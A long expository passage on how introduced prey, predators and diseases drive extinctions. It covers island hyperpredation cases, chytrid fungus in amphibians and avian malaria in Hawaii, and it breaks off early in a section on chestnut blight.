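Macquarie Island, which is treeless and lies far south-west of New Zealand, had its own subspecies of parakeet when sealers began working there in 1810. In *How the Macquarie Island Parakeet Became Extinct*, Taylor (1979) used early visitors' accounts to investigate why the bird survived alongside cats for at least 60 years and then disappeared in about ten.

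The sealers ate parakeets and caught others to sell as cage birds. Dogs and cats were living wild on the island by 1820, though the dogs seem to have died out later. Even so, parakeets were common enough in 1877 for shipwrecked men to knock them down with stones, and they were still very numerous in 1880. People had released rabbits in 1879, and these were soon swarming over the northern end of the island. The last definite sighting of a parakeet was in early 1890. A naturalist who visited in 1894 found many large cats and met sealers who had not seen a parakeet in their two years there.

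Taylor's explanation is that rabbits kept more cats alive through the winter. In summer, while the parakeets were nesting, millions of breeding seabirds gave the cats easy food. Most of the seabirds left for the winter, and there were no small mammals to eat, so few cats could survive until spring. Once rabbits provided food all year, more cats survived and killed more parakeets. Wekas, the flightless rails that had also preyed on snipe on Big South Cape, probably contributed. People introduced them in 1872 and again in 1879, and they became abundant in the 1880s. Taylor suggests that young rabbits fed the wekas and that cats may have eaten fewer wekas once they had rabbits. Rats were probably not involved, since nobody recorded them on the island until 1908.

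The dates fit this account well, but the evidence about the cats is thin. Sealers seldom went inland, where most of the cats probably lived. In 1888, with the parakeets nearly gone, a customs officer asked several people about the island's animals and found only one who had seen a wild cat. The wekas might also have multiplied without the rabbits. Taylor does not discuss it, but the rabbits may have harmed the parakeets directly by eating the tussock grass in which the parakeets nested.

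### Island foxes and golden eagles

Island foxes live only on California's Channel Islands, where each of six islands has its own subspecies. Gary Roemer began studying them on Santa Cruz Island in 1993. Over 17 months, he found 21 of the foxes he was following dead, and golden eagles appeared to have killed 19 of them, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Nowhere to Run Nowhere to Hide*. Fox populations also collapsed on two neighbouring islands, Santa Rosa and San Miguel.

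UC Davis' *Fox or Eagle* reports that the eagles had come from the mainland and lived mainly on feral pigs, but also killed many foxes. Coonan (2005) calls this hyperpredation, with the pigs on Santa Cruz supporting the eagles. Introduced prey can therefore endanger native animals on other islands if the predator can fly between them.

Introduced species can harm native ones by feeding their predators. Roemer (2001), in *Feral pigs facilitate hyperpredation by golden eagles*, calls this effect subtler than competition, predation or disease, but equally severe. In 2001, UC Santa Cruz quoted the researchers as saying that theirs was the first documented case of an introduced species causing a native one to decline through apparent competition. Taylor had proposed the same process for Macquarie two decades earlier, but nobody had followed individual parakeets and found out what killed them.

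The pigs were only part of the explanation. Bald eagles, which ate mostly fish, seabirds and marine mammals and generally left foxes alone, had once nested on the islands and defended their territories against golden eagles. The pesticide DDT eliminated the bald eagles, and the Santa Barbara Independent's *Path of the Island Fox* (2026) dates their absence to 1952–2000. Golden eagles did not arrive in large numbers until the 1990s, about 40 years after the bald eagles disappeared, so something else must have determined the timing. Coonan suggests that the golden eagles may have come from a growing mainland population.

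Collins and Latta (2009), in *Food habits of nesting golden eagles*, list four emergency measures that the National Park Service and The Nature Conservancy took: moving golden eagles off the islands, breeding foxes in captivity, bringing back bald eagles and eradicating the pigs on Santa Cruz. Removing only the pigs would have been risky. Holt and Bonsall note that abruptly removing one prey species often increases predation on another in the short term, and hungry eagles might have killed the last foxes before leaving or starving.

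The foxes recovered quickly. The table combines population estimates from the National Park Service's *Endangered Island Fox* and its later update, *Continued Trend in Island Fox Recovery*.

| Island | 1999–2000 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Miguel | 15 | 320 | 577 |
| Santa Rosa | 15 | 390 | 894 |
| Santa Cruz | under 70 | about 1,000 | 1,100 |

By 2008, conservationists had moved 44 golden eagles and released 254 foxes. In 2016 the US government took these three subspecies off the endangered list. LAist's *Channel Islands foxes to be removed from endangered species list* reports that officials called theirs the fastest recovery of any mammal under the Endangered Species Act. However, the foxes have not regained their lost genetic diversity. USC Dornsife's *Saved from extinction, Southern California's Channel Island foxes now face new threat* reports that the losses were greatest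 on San Miguel and Santa Rosa.

The recovery is strong evidence that golden eagles caused the decline. It is weaker evidence of how much the pigs contributed, because managers took all four measures within a few years of each other.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*) reached the western Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military equipment salvaged from the New Guinea area. It spread slowly from the harbour, and the native forest birds disappeared as it became common. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, set out traps baited with birds. Snakes attacked the bait very often where bird populations had declined, but seldom or never where those populations were stable.

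Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, also considered pesticides, disease, competition and habitat loss. They found no sign of a serious introduced disease. The war and the military construction that followed destroyed much forest, but no forest species disappeared at that time, and most of the native birds could live in disturbed habitat. They concluded that the snake caused the decline or loss of virtually all the forest birds.

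By 1998, only 3 of 13 native forest bird species survived on Guam. A later count by Island Conservation (2025) lists 10 of 12 species as lost and the other two as functionally extinct. Most of these were local extinctions, because the birds still lived on other islands or in captivity. Of the birds the snake eliminated, Fritts and Rodda list only the Guam flycatcher as extinct everywhere.

In 1985 one site in northern Guam had about 100 snakes per hectare, more than ten times the usual density for snakes of that size. Much of their prey was introduced. A resident had released green anole lizards around 1955 to control insects. Anoles sleep at the ends of twigs, where the snakes hunt at night. In a 1985 sample, anoles made up 52 per cent of the lizards that snakes had eaten, but only 4 per cent of those that biologists collected. Another introduced lizard, the curious skink, later became the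 main prey of most snakes, while the largest snakes also ate introduced rats.

Fritts and Rodda argue that the introduced prey could withstand the snake because they had evolved with similar predators. In the model, such prey would have a lower *a* and could tolerate more snakes. In one experiment, a house gecko that people probably brought to Guam in prehistoric times fled from a simulated predator in 76 per cent of trials, while a native gecko fled in 37 per cent. They think that without introduced prey the snake could never have become so numerous and would have had almost nothing to eat in northern Guam in 1985.

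The snakes also ate native lizards. By 1995 Guam's forests had roughly six kilograms of native blue-tailed skinks per hectare, compared with 16 kilograms of introduced curious skinks. The curious skink boomed in the 1970s and 1980s, too late to explain the first bird losses. Many birds had disappeared from southern Guam in the 1950s and 1960s, when the snakes' introduced food was mainly rats, shrews and anoles. The case for introduced prey is stronger in the north, where birds survived into the 1980s. After those birds had gone, the snakes' numbers fell somewhat but remained high, and Fritts and Rodda saw no reason why the snakes could not live on introduced prey indefinitely.

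### More prey and fewer extinctions in Mexico

Introduced mammals caused 18 of the 19 animal extinctions on the islands of northwest Mexico, according to Donlan (2002), in *Island Conservation Action in Northwest México*. Donlan and Wilcox (2008), in *Diversity, invasive species and extinctions in insular ecosystems*, found that islands off western Mexico with no extinctions had twice as many species of alternative prey as islands where invasive predators had caused extinctions. This suggests that other food does not always make predators more dangerous.

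The populations that survived also had an estimated carrying capacity (K) 27 times that of the populations that died out. K does not affect survival in the model, because the threshold is r/a, but in the model a bird population can also shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. A real population of a few dozen animals can die out by chance, or a predator can kill them all before it runs out of food. *Extirpation of an insular subspecies by a single introduced cat* describes how one cat eliminated an endemic deer mouse from Estanque Island. Predators usually decline as their prey become scarce, but this gave the mice little protection because the only possible decline was the loss of the one cat.

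On such islands, other prey may save the native species by taking up the predator's time. While a cat is eating a lizard, it isn't hunting mice, so extra prey lower *a* immediately. They raise P more slowly, as better-fed cats survive and breed. In the earlier example, birds could survive 50 cats if the rabbits lowered *a* from 0.01 to less than 0.006. If the rabbits halved *a* while the number of cats stayed at 20, the birds would increase from a third of K to two-thirds.

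Extra prey are therefore more likely to help native species where something other than food limits the predators, such as territorial fighting or a larger predator. Holt and Bonsall report that livestock near India's Gir sanctuary draw lion attacks away from wild prey. Using models, Bate and Hilker (2012) found in *Rabbits protecting birds* that hyperpredation generally weakens if predators become full, interfere with each other or compete for things other than prey. Native prey can even increase if the new prey provide too little food for the time they take to catch and eat. But in some versions of the model, interference and competition made hyperpredation worse.

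Taylor's account of Macquarie describes prey both diverting predators and sustaining them. Seabirds drew cats away from nesting parakeets in summer but were absent in winter, when rabbits could keep many cats alive until spring.

Donlan and Wilcox's result is also compatible with hyperpredation because they counted species of prey, and hyperpredation depends on how much food the prey provide. A single species of rabbit could feed hundreds of cats, while ten scarce species might distract a few cats without supporting many more. Their finding is also a correlation, and the islands with more kinds of prey may have differed in other ways that helped native animals survive. It is a good reason not to assume that extra prey always harm native animals, but it does not contradict the evidence from the Channel Islands, where researchers identified the predator, its main food and the foxes it killed.

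### Causes that a count can miss

Before Taylor's article, writers had blamed the loss of the Macquarie parakeet on cats, dogs or wekas, and had not discussed the rabbits. A count based on their accounts would correctly list the extinction under predation, since predators probably killed the birds, but it would omit the rabbits, which may have been decisive. There is no sign that rabbits competed with the parakeets for food. The parakeets fed largely on small animals in heaps of seaweed on the shore.

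Nobody knows how often introduced prey have contributed to extinctions by keeping predators numerous. In the three island cases, Macquarie lost a subspecies, the foxes recovered, and the snake on Guam is known to have eliminated only one full species of bird. But many islands have both introduced cats and introduced rabbits or mice, so these prey may have contributed to a fair number of the extinctions that biologists attribute to predators.

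Apparent competition can also be mistaken for ordinary competition. After people introduced snowshoe hares to Newfoundland, arctic hares disappeared from the island's forests and survived only on the tundra. In 1967 a biologist suggested that the snowshoe hares fed a growing population of lynx, which ate the arctic hares. A year later the ecologist Robert MacArthur cited the disappearance as evidence of competition between the hares. Holt used the case to illustrate apparent competition, though he could not rule out ordinary competition. Holt and Bonsall report that later work points to red foxes as the main predator.

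Taylor was also concerned about Antipodes Island, south-east of New Zealand, which had two endemic parakeets. Mice had reached it by 1907 and seemed fairly harmless, but they would make it easier for cats to live there if any came ashore.

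## Chytrid fungus and amphibians

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects frogs, toads and salamanders. It persists in species that survive infection while eliminating others. Common host species can sustain a disease in this way, much as introduced rabbits sustain cat populations.

Reports of vanishing frogs multiplied in the 1980s. According to *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines*, many species disappeared from places that people seemed to have barely disturbed, and some biologists wondered whether the declines were natural fluctuations. In 1998, researchers identified the chytrid fungus in dead frogs from Australia and Panama.

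### How it kills, and how people spread it

The fungus spreads as microscopic spores that swim through water. In a frog's skin, the spores grow into capsules that release more spores. Frogs absorb water and salts through their skin. *Enzootic frog pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Asian tropics* describes how the infection thickens the skin's outer layer and disrupts this absorption until the heart stops. Tadpoles carry the fungus in their mouthparts and usually survive at least until they change into adults.

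*Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues, 2018) compared the genomes of 234 samples of the fungus from around the world. Samples from the Korean peninsula had about three times as many genetic differences between them as those of any other lineage. A long-established population builds up such variety, while its offshoots carry only part of it. The wild Korean frogs also had no symptoms, as expected if they had evolved with the fungus. Only eight samples came from the Korean lineage, but a 2026 paper, *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages*, still gives East Asia as the most likely origin.

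One lineage of the fungus has caused most of the known amphibian declines. In the laboratory, it killed more young common toads than three other lineages did. O'Hanlon and colleagues estimated from its mutation rate that the lineage arose between 50 and 120 years ago, though their margin of error extends back to 1809. An earlier study, using a mutation rate about 300 times slower, had put its age at 26,000 years. Museum specimens show that some form of the fungus was in the United States by 1888 and in Brazil by 1894, according to *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians*. Those early infections may have come from milder lineages.

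People ship live amphibians between continents as food, pets and laboratory animals. The trade in African clawed frogs and farmed North American bullfrogs probably did much to spread the fungus. O'Hanlon and colleagues identified ten cases in which traded amphibians carried strains from another region. Some amphibians also travel by accident, as when Asian toads reached Madagascar hidden in mining equipment.

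### The global assessment

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5 per cent of those then described. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, a decade or more before scientists discovered the fungus.

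Most of the evidence about rats and cats comes from islands, but this disease has done much of its damage on continents. Of the 501 species, 228 were in Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, 200 were in South America, and none were in Asia. Declines were worst among large species, species that live in permanent water, and species from constantly wet regions. The fungus dies when it dries out, and large amphibians replace their losses more slowly because they take longer to mature.

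Scheele and colleagues rank the fungus with cats, which threaten 430 species, and rodents, which threaten 420. Those two figures come from Doherty and his co-authors, who counted only threatened and extinct species, whereas the 501 can include amphibians that lost less than a fifth of their numbers. The extinctions are easier to compare. The 90 amphibian extinctions outnumber those that Doherty's team linked to cats or to rodents, so the fungus may have eliminated more species than either, although many of the 90 are only presumed extinct.

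To attribute a decline to the disease, Scheele and colleagues looked for evidence that infections had killed animals in the wild. Where they had no such evidence, they accepted declines that fitted the way the disease usually behaves. By their grading, 4.6 per cent of the species had robust surveys from before and after the decline, 83.8 per cent had one or more lines of indirect evidence, and 11.6 per cent had only an expert's opinion.

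Lambert and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce these grades from the published data table. More than half changed, and many fell from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. In the columns for indirect evidence, 22 per cent of the cells were blank or held unclear entries such as "likely (no data)". The team also checked the references for the 23 species with the highest grade, and could not clearly confirm that grade for more than three-quarters of them. For 21 species that supposedly had indirect evidence, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion.

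In *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied that those columns held only part of their evidence. They had drawn on 454 references, and a large group of specialists had cross-checked the assessments. They also defended their use of papers that attributed declines to other causes, since many of these predate the discovery of the fungus. For example, a 1989 study noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, but later research showed that the disease was involved.

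In their reply, Scheele and colleagues explain why an old paper might attribute a decline to drought when the fungus caused it, but they are less convincing on whether anyone else can retrace the grades. If the experts relied on evidence outside the table, readers need to know what it was for each species, and the eight worked examples cover fewer than 2 per cent of the 501 species. The total is therefore an informed estimate, although the reply calls the evidence for it "unambiguous". In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Wallach and Lundgren cite the critique by Lambert's team because they have the same objection to expert opinion about Australian mammals. But Lambert's team accepts that the disease has severely harmed amphibians, and disputes only how many species it has affected and which ones.

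### Sites surveyed before and after

In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, the biologist Karen Lips recalls an outbreak she saw in December 1996, when she returned to a protected site in Central America and found far fewer frogs along some of its streams. The forest was intact and the weather was good for frogs, but many of the frogs her team caught died in their hands. Over the next few weeks they found dozens more dead or dying, and later learned that the animals had the fungus.

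In the mountains beside Manu National Park in Peru, 55 amphibian species lived between 1,200 and 3,800 metres before a chytrid outbreak in the early 2000s. Nineteen of them then disappeared, according to *Epizootic to enzootic transition of a fungal disease in tropical Andean frogs*.

Biologists can test museum specimens to study declines that happened before anyone knew of the fungus. At the Boracéia Biological Station in Brazil, frogs declined steeply around 1979. In *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tested preserved frogs from the station for the fungus's DNA and compared them with frogs living there now.

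| When collectors sampled the frogs | Tested | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s and 1970s, before the decline | 230 | 0 (0%) |
| 1983–1988, after the decline | 97 | 57 (59%) |
| 2022–2024 | 539 | 159 (29%) |

DNA decay probably doesn't explain why no infections were found before 1979. The DNA fragments from the 1970s were mostly long enough for the test to work, and pathologists who examined skin from 21 of the early frogs under a microscope found no fungus either. All the strains the team could identify from 1983 belonged to the lineage behind most declines elsewhere. But nobody collected frogs at Boracéia between 1978 and 1982, so it is unclear from the specimens whether the fungus arrived shortly before the decline or shortly after it began. Other researchers have blamed extreme weather and climate change, which could also have made the frogs more vulnerable to infection.

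In the 1980s, the fungus was present in 34 of 42 frogs from species that had not declined, but in none of 15 from species that had. Boyette and colleagues suggest that those 15 escaped exposure because their three species all breed on land. The species that had almost completely disappeared bred in streams, and collectors had none left to test. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and depends on very few frogs.

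The evidence from Costa Rica is harder to interpret. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* tested 1,016 museum frogs and found the fungus in one collected in 1964, 23 years before the country's major decline in 1987. Infections stayed rare and local until the 1980s, then became three times as common and spread across the country. The fungus can evidently be present for decades before a collapse, perhaps because a milder lineage arrives first. Monteverde, the cloud forest where the golden toad lived, also lost many of its frogs in 1987, but *Riding the Wave* notes that there is no direct evidence of an outbreak there that year.

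### Why a disease usually fades first

A disease that kills its hosts also removes the animals it needs to infect. In the simplest model, the number of infected animals changes each day by

βSI − (m + g)I

Here S is the number of susceptible animals, I is the number infected, β is the transmission rate, and m and g are the rates at which infected animals die and recover. The first term is the number of new infections and the second is the number of infections that end. The disease spreads only while S is greater than (m + g)/β.

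Suppose β is 0.0002 and m and g add up to 0.05 a day, so an infection lasts 20 days on average. The threshold is 0.05/0.0002, or 250 animals. In a population of 1,000 frogs, the first infected frog infects about 0.2 others a day, or about four before it dies or recovers. When 250 susceptible frogs are left, each infected frog infects one more on average. Below that number, infections end faster than new ones begin.

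The epidemic continues past 250 because frogs that are already infected keep infecting others for a while. If no frogs are born and none catches the disease twice, about 20 of the 1,000 escape infection. The disease would therefore disappear before the frog population did, even if every infected frog died.

*Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (2005) reports that, in the simplest models, a disease never wipes out its host if it has only one host species and spreads less as its hosts thin out. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an article on a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, reported no known case of a disease wiping out its only host species.

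### What defeats the limit

The threshold disappears if a reservoir host keeps supplying infections. If 100 infected frogs of a hardier species lived in the same stream and passed on the fungus at the same rate, each susceptible frog would have a 2 per cent chance of infection every day, whether 1,000 of its species remained or ten. Half of the susceptible frogs would catch the disease within about five weeks. Grey squirrels are such a reservoir for the virus that kills red squirrels in Britain.

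The chytrid has many possible reservoirs. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports infections in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species tested, far more than are known to have declined. At Boracéia in 1983, 93 per cent of frogs from species that had not declined were infected, and Boyette and colleagues suggest that these frogs passed the fungus to more vulnerable ones. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* also counts tadpoles as reservoirs, so a species can catch the fungus from its own young even when no hardier species lives nearby.

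A disease can also outlast its hosts if it survives outside them. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome, which has eliminated bats from parts of North America, can live in caves without bats. Chytrid spores spread through water, so a frog can catch the disease from a stream without touching another frog. *Dynamics of Chytridiomycosis during the Breeding Season in an Australian Alpine Amphibian* (Brannelly, Hunter and colleagues, 2015) compared two populations of alpine treefrogs. One was 90 times as dense as the other, but infection was only about 3.5 times as common in the denser population. A very low density did not stop the disease in these frogs, though two sites are too few to establish a rule.

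Animals may also keep meeting when few are left, especially to mate. Tasmanian devils spread their cancer by biting, which they do most often around mating, so biologists feared the cancer could wipe them out even without a reservoir. Frogs also gather to breed, and infection increased through the breeding season in both treefrog populations, though other seasonal changes could have caused the increase.

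Finally, chance can eliminate a very small population. The 20 frogs that survive in the model could all die in one dry summer or leave no young. The last known members of the tree snail *Partula turgida* died in London Zoo from a single-celled parasite, after other causes had eliminated the species in the wild. With the chytrid, small numbers probably matter most at the end, after reservoirs and infected water have kept an epidemic going far below the threshold. As this would predict, species with small ranges declined more severely. However, Scheele and colleagues point out that a wide range is more likely to include places that do not suit the fungus, and that extinction is easier to confirm in a small range.

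### The survivors, and a second chytrid

Few species have recovered. Scheele and colleagues reported in 2019 that only 60 of the 292 surviving species with known population trends showed early signs of recovery. Most of these signs were small increases in single populations. A species that had lost more than 90 per cent of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovering. Nobody had shown that any treatment worked in the wild.

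Newer surveys have found a few frog species that seemed lost. In *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* (2025), researchers looked for traces of DNA from ten threatened species in southern Brazil. They detected two, including *Cycloramphus cedrensis*, which nobody had recorded for more than 40 years. They also found the fungus at nine of the 12 sites, so some threatened frogs are living alongside it.

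At Boracéia, surveys from 2022 to 2024 found 12 of the 17 species that Boyette and colleagues had sampled from the museum. The other five may be locally extinct or too rare to find. About 30 per cent of frogs now have the fungus, both in species that declined and those that did not. Boyette and colleagues think the species that declined may have evolved to tolerate it, but they did not test whether infected frogs survive better than their ancestors did.

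A second chytrid, *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, mainly attacks salamanders. Scientists discovered it in 2013 after fire salamander populations collapsed in northern Europe. It too came from Asia, probably through the pet trade. Scheele and colleagues attributed only one of their 501 declines to it, the fire salamander's, but warned that it could cause more if people carried it to new regions. A 2026 review, *The Multifaceted Importance of Amphibians*, still describes it as a severe future threat. The fungus can also infect frogs, which might then become a reservoir of infection for nearby salamanders.

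## Avian malaria in Hawaii and chestnut blight in North America

Avian malaria in Hawaii and chestnut blight in North America both killed most of the hosts they reached. Malaria has contributed to the extinction of many Hawaiian birds. The American chestnut still has hundreds of millions of living stems, but very few grow large enough to flower. Reservoir hosts alone do not explain the different outcomes, because both diseases, like the chytrid fungus, can persist in hosts that survive infection.

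### How malaria reached the honeycreepers

Honeycreepers are small Hawaiian forest birds descended from a finch that colonised the islands about 3.5 to 5 million years ago. According to *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient in Hawaiian honeycreepers*, more than 50 species and subspecies evolved from it. They were probably never exposed to malaria until people brought it to the islands, and nearly all of them have little resistance to it.

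The parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, is a single-celled organism that multiplies in red blood cells. It needs mosquitoes to spread between birds, and Hawaii had none until ships brought the southern house mosquito in 1826. *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite* dates the parasite's discovery in native birds to the late 1930s. By then, according to Bishop Museum's *Disrupting a Delicate Balance*, people had imported many foreign birds for hunting and to control farm pests. Some of these birds probably carried the parasite.

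The Japanese white-eye, an introduced bird, can carry malaria without apparent harm. Researchers have isolated the same malaria lineage from a white-eye and from a native honeycreeper, the ʻapapane, according to *Transinfection of Wolbachia wAlbB into Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes*. A larger study, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, sampled more than 4,000 birds on four islands. *Avian malaria now detected across nearly all mosquito habitats in Hawaiʻi* reports that both native and introduced species could infect mosquitoes, even with very few parasites in their blood. Malaria can therefore keep spreading after the most vulnerable birds in a forest have died.

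By the late 1800s, three honeycreepers that had once lived from the coast to the mountain forests were very rare below 900 metres. Livestock, fire and logging had damaged much of the lowland forest, but the birds also disappeared from places that seemed fairly undisturbed. In 1968 the biologist Warner proposed that introduced diseases were responsible. Van Riper and colleagues later supported this with laboratory and field experiments on malaria. Their work explained why the birds were missing from the lowlands, where warmth lets mosquitoes breed all year.

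However, the birds had become rare in the lowlands decades before anyone found malaria in them. Either the parasite was already there and nobody had looked for it, or something else began the decline. One candidate is avian pox, a viral disease that mosquitoes also spread. It causes tumour-like growths on bare skin, which can stop a bird from feeding or flying properly. The evidence that malaria is responsible is much stronger for recent declines, because biologists have followed the birds and tested them for the parasite.

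### How many birds malaria has eliminated

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service counts 39 of 56 honeycreeper species as extinct and lists 11 of the other 17 as endangered or threatened. It says elsewhere that 23 species have died out since mosquitoes arrived, and links many of those losses to malaria and pox. If both figures use the same list, about 16 species died out too early for mosquitoes to be the cause.

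In 2023 the service declared eight Hawaiian forest birds extinct. Six were honeycreepers: the poʻouli, the Kauaʻi ʻakialoa, the Maui ʻākepa, the Molokaʻi creeper, the Kauaʻi nukupuʻu and the Maui nukupuʻu. The others were the Kauaʻi ʻōʻō, a honeyeater, and the kāmaʻo, a thrush. Rats, cats and forest damage also harmed some of these birds, so the list does not show how many of the extinctions malaria caused.

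Szabo and colleagues found that the Hawaiian Islands had lost 36 bird species and subspecies since 1500, more than any other centre of extinction they identified. They linked 29 bird losses in total to disease, so at least seven of Hawaii's losses did not have disease listed as a cause.

### What one infected bite does

Infection experiments show that malaria is deadly to birds that have not evolved with it. The ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper, has a 90 per cent chance of dying after a single bite from an infected mosquito, according to the Fish and Wildlife Service. In a comparable experiment, 13 of 20 Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, a yellow-green honeycreeper, died after one bite. The ʻamakihi came from forest above the mosquitoes' range, so their ancestors probably had little exposure to the disease.

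*The Strategy to Survive Primary Malaria Infection* reports a higher survival rate in European siskins, which belong to the same family as honeycreepers. Researchers infected ten siskins with *Plasmodium relictum*, and two died. The parasite was in an average of 55 per cent of the birds' red blood cells at the peak of infection and 0.3 per cent twenty days later. The comparison is imperfect because the siskins had a different lineage of the parasite from the one in Hawaii, but the results suggest that some birds can survive very heavy infections. *The Pathology of Fatal Avian Malaria* (Gulliver, Hunter and colleagues, 2022) identifies survivors like these as the reservoir for malaria in wild birds.

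Malaria that kills 90 per cent of infected birds need not eliminate a species if few birds are bitten. If infected mosquitoes bit a quarter of the ʻiʻiwi in a forest each year, malaria would kill about 22 per cent of them annually, on top of deaths from other causes. In a cold forest where infected mosquitoes bit one bird in a hundred each year, it would kill less than 1 per cent. The survival of a sensitive species therefore depends largely on how many mosquitoes live in its habitat.

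Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi now thrive in some lowland forests where malaria is common, although most of the higher-elevation birds used in experiments died. Lowland populations may have evolved to tolerate the parasite. *Mitigating Future Avian Malaria Threats to Hawaiian Forest Birds from Climate Change* describes them as malaria-tolerant and predicts that ʻapapane at middle and high elevations would decline by less than 20 per cent even under the worst climate projection. It uses the ʻiʻiwi as a guide to what may happen to the rarer species, most of which survive only at high elevations.

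### The refuge above the mosquitoes

Cold limits malaria by keeping mosquitoes scarce and slowing the parasite's development inside them. For decades the cold protected the birds in Hawaii's highest forests. As the climate warms, mosquitoes are moving upslope and the safe area is shrinking towards the summits. Kauaʻi's highest point is only about 1,600 metres, so its birds have little room to move up.

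A failed release on Maui showed how quickly a forest can become unsafe for native birds because of malaria. Conservationists had spent years restoring Nakula, a reserve high on the volcano Haleakalā, for the kiwikiu, a native honeycreeper. Earlier surveys had found few mosquitoes there. In 2019 they moved in wild and captive birds, and at least nine of 13 apparently died of malaria, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaii Endangered Bird Program To End After 9 Die*. A new survey then found more than 7.6 times as many mosquitoes as the previous one, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

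Pigs add to the problem by giving mosquitoes places to breed. They dig wallows that hold rainwater, and they hollow out fallen tree fern trunks to eat the starchy core, leaving troughs where larvae can grow. Removing pigs should help, but it may not be enough. Doucette (2026), in *Holding the Mosquito Line*, notes that the restoration at Nakula had included fencing the area and removing hoofed animals, yet malaria killed the kiwikiu. Mosquitoes can also breed in bogs and along stream edges, and adults can fly in from outside a fence.

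On Kauaʻi, malaria has probably eliminated the last wild ʻakikiki, a small grey and white honeycreeper. Using monitoring records from 2015 to 2022, Justin Hite, Lisa Crampton and Eben Paxton found that the birds' nesting success stayed fairly stable, but adult survival fell sharply as malaria infections increased. Rats are a less likely cause because they would usually take many eggs and chicks as well as adults. The evidence is correlational, but infection experiments on related birds make malaria a very plausible explanation.

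Biologists last saw a wild ʻakikiki on 29 August 2025, according to *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (Maui Now, 2026). There were 31 in captivity in September 2026. That October, only a few ʻakekeʻe, another Kauaʻi honeycreeper, remained in the wild. Even the Kauaʻi ʻamakihi, a relative of the species that tolerates malaria on Hawaiʻi Island, had become rare. Schneck reports in *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria* (2026) that conservationists are considering moving Kauaʻi's birds to islands with higher forests.

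Introduced birds now outnumber native ones in many parts of Kauaʻi, according to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project (KFBRP, 2026). Competition could explain this, but so could malaria if it killed the native birds and spared the introduced ones. Introduced birds may also contribute to the native birds' decline by infecting mosquitoes, even where the two groups don't compete for food.

### Mosquito releases and their pause in 2026

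Conservationists have tried to suppress mosquitoes by releasing males whose strain of *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium, differs from the strain in wild mosquitoes. When these males mate with wild females, the eggs do not hatch. Male mosquitoes do not bite, so releasing them does not spread malaria.

Birds, Not Mosquitoes, a coalition of government agencies and conservation groups, began large-scale releases on Maui in November 2023. Twice a week, helicopters dropped mosquitoes in paper-pulp pods over about 12 square kilometres of forest, releasing more than 25 million males in the first year. The coalition aimed for ten released males for every wild one. At that ratio, about ten in eleven matings would produce no young if released and wild males were equally good at finding mates. Officials had predicted in *Suppression of Mosquitoes on East Maui* (2022) that repeated releases would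 cut the wild population by perhaps 90 per cent. Scientific American reported that the same method had reduced dengue-carrying mosquitoes by 90 per cent on two islands in China.

Steep Hawaiian forest is a harder place to use it. Fertile mosquitoes can keep flying in from untreated areas, so the releases would have to continue indefinitely. In Hawaii, conservationists had to have males reared on the US mainland and shipped in every week. On Kauaʻi, where releases began in February 2025, they combined them with a bacterial insecticide that kills larvae. DLNR's *Releasing Mosquitoes to Help Kaua’i’s Forest Birds* explains that killing larvae first leaves fewer wild males for the released ones to compete with. (DLNR is the state's Department of Land and Natural Resources.)

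*In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) reports that the coalition had received more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4 million from the state, but by November 2026 its next steps were unclear. On 1 December, *Protecting Hawaiʻi's Native Birds Through Wolbachia* (The Wolbachia Project, 2026) announced a pause in the releases. Doucette had described traps on Maui catching fewer wild females, but mosquito numbers vary so much with rain and temperature that a few low counts could be due to the weather. Slow-breeding birds such as the kiwikiu might need years to respond even to a large fall in malaria.

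### How chestnut blight kills a trunk and spares the roots

The American chestnut once grew from Maine to Alabama and west to the Mississippi, and in some places it made up as much as 45 per cent of the canopy. *Comparison of the transcriptomes of American chestnut (Castanea dentata) and Chinese chestnut* traces the blight to infected nursery trees from Asia. People first noticed it in the Bronx in 1904. By the 1950s the fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, had killed about 4.2 billion stems, according to *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations*.

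The fungus enters through a wound in the bark and releases oxalic acid, which makes the surrounding tissue acidic enough to harm the tree. Fungal threads then spread through the cambium, the thin layer beneath the bark where the trunk grows, and form a sunken patch of dead tissue called a canker. Everything above the canker dies. *A threshold level of oxalate oxidase transgene expression reduces Cryphonectria parasitica-induced necrosis* explains that the canker eventually stops water and nutrients from passing.

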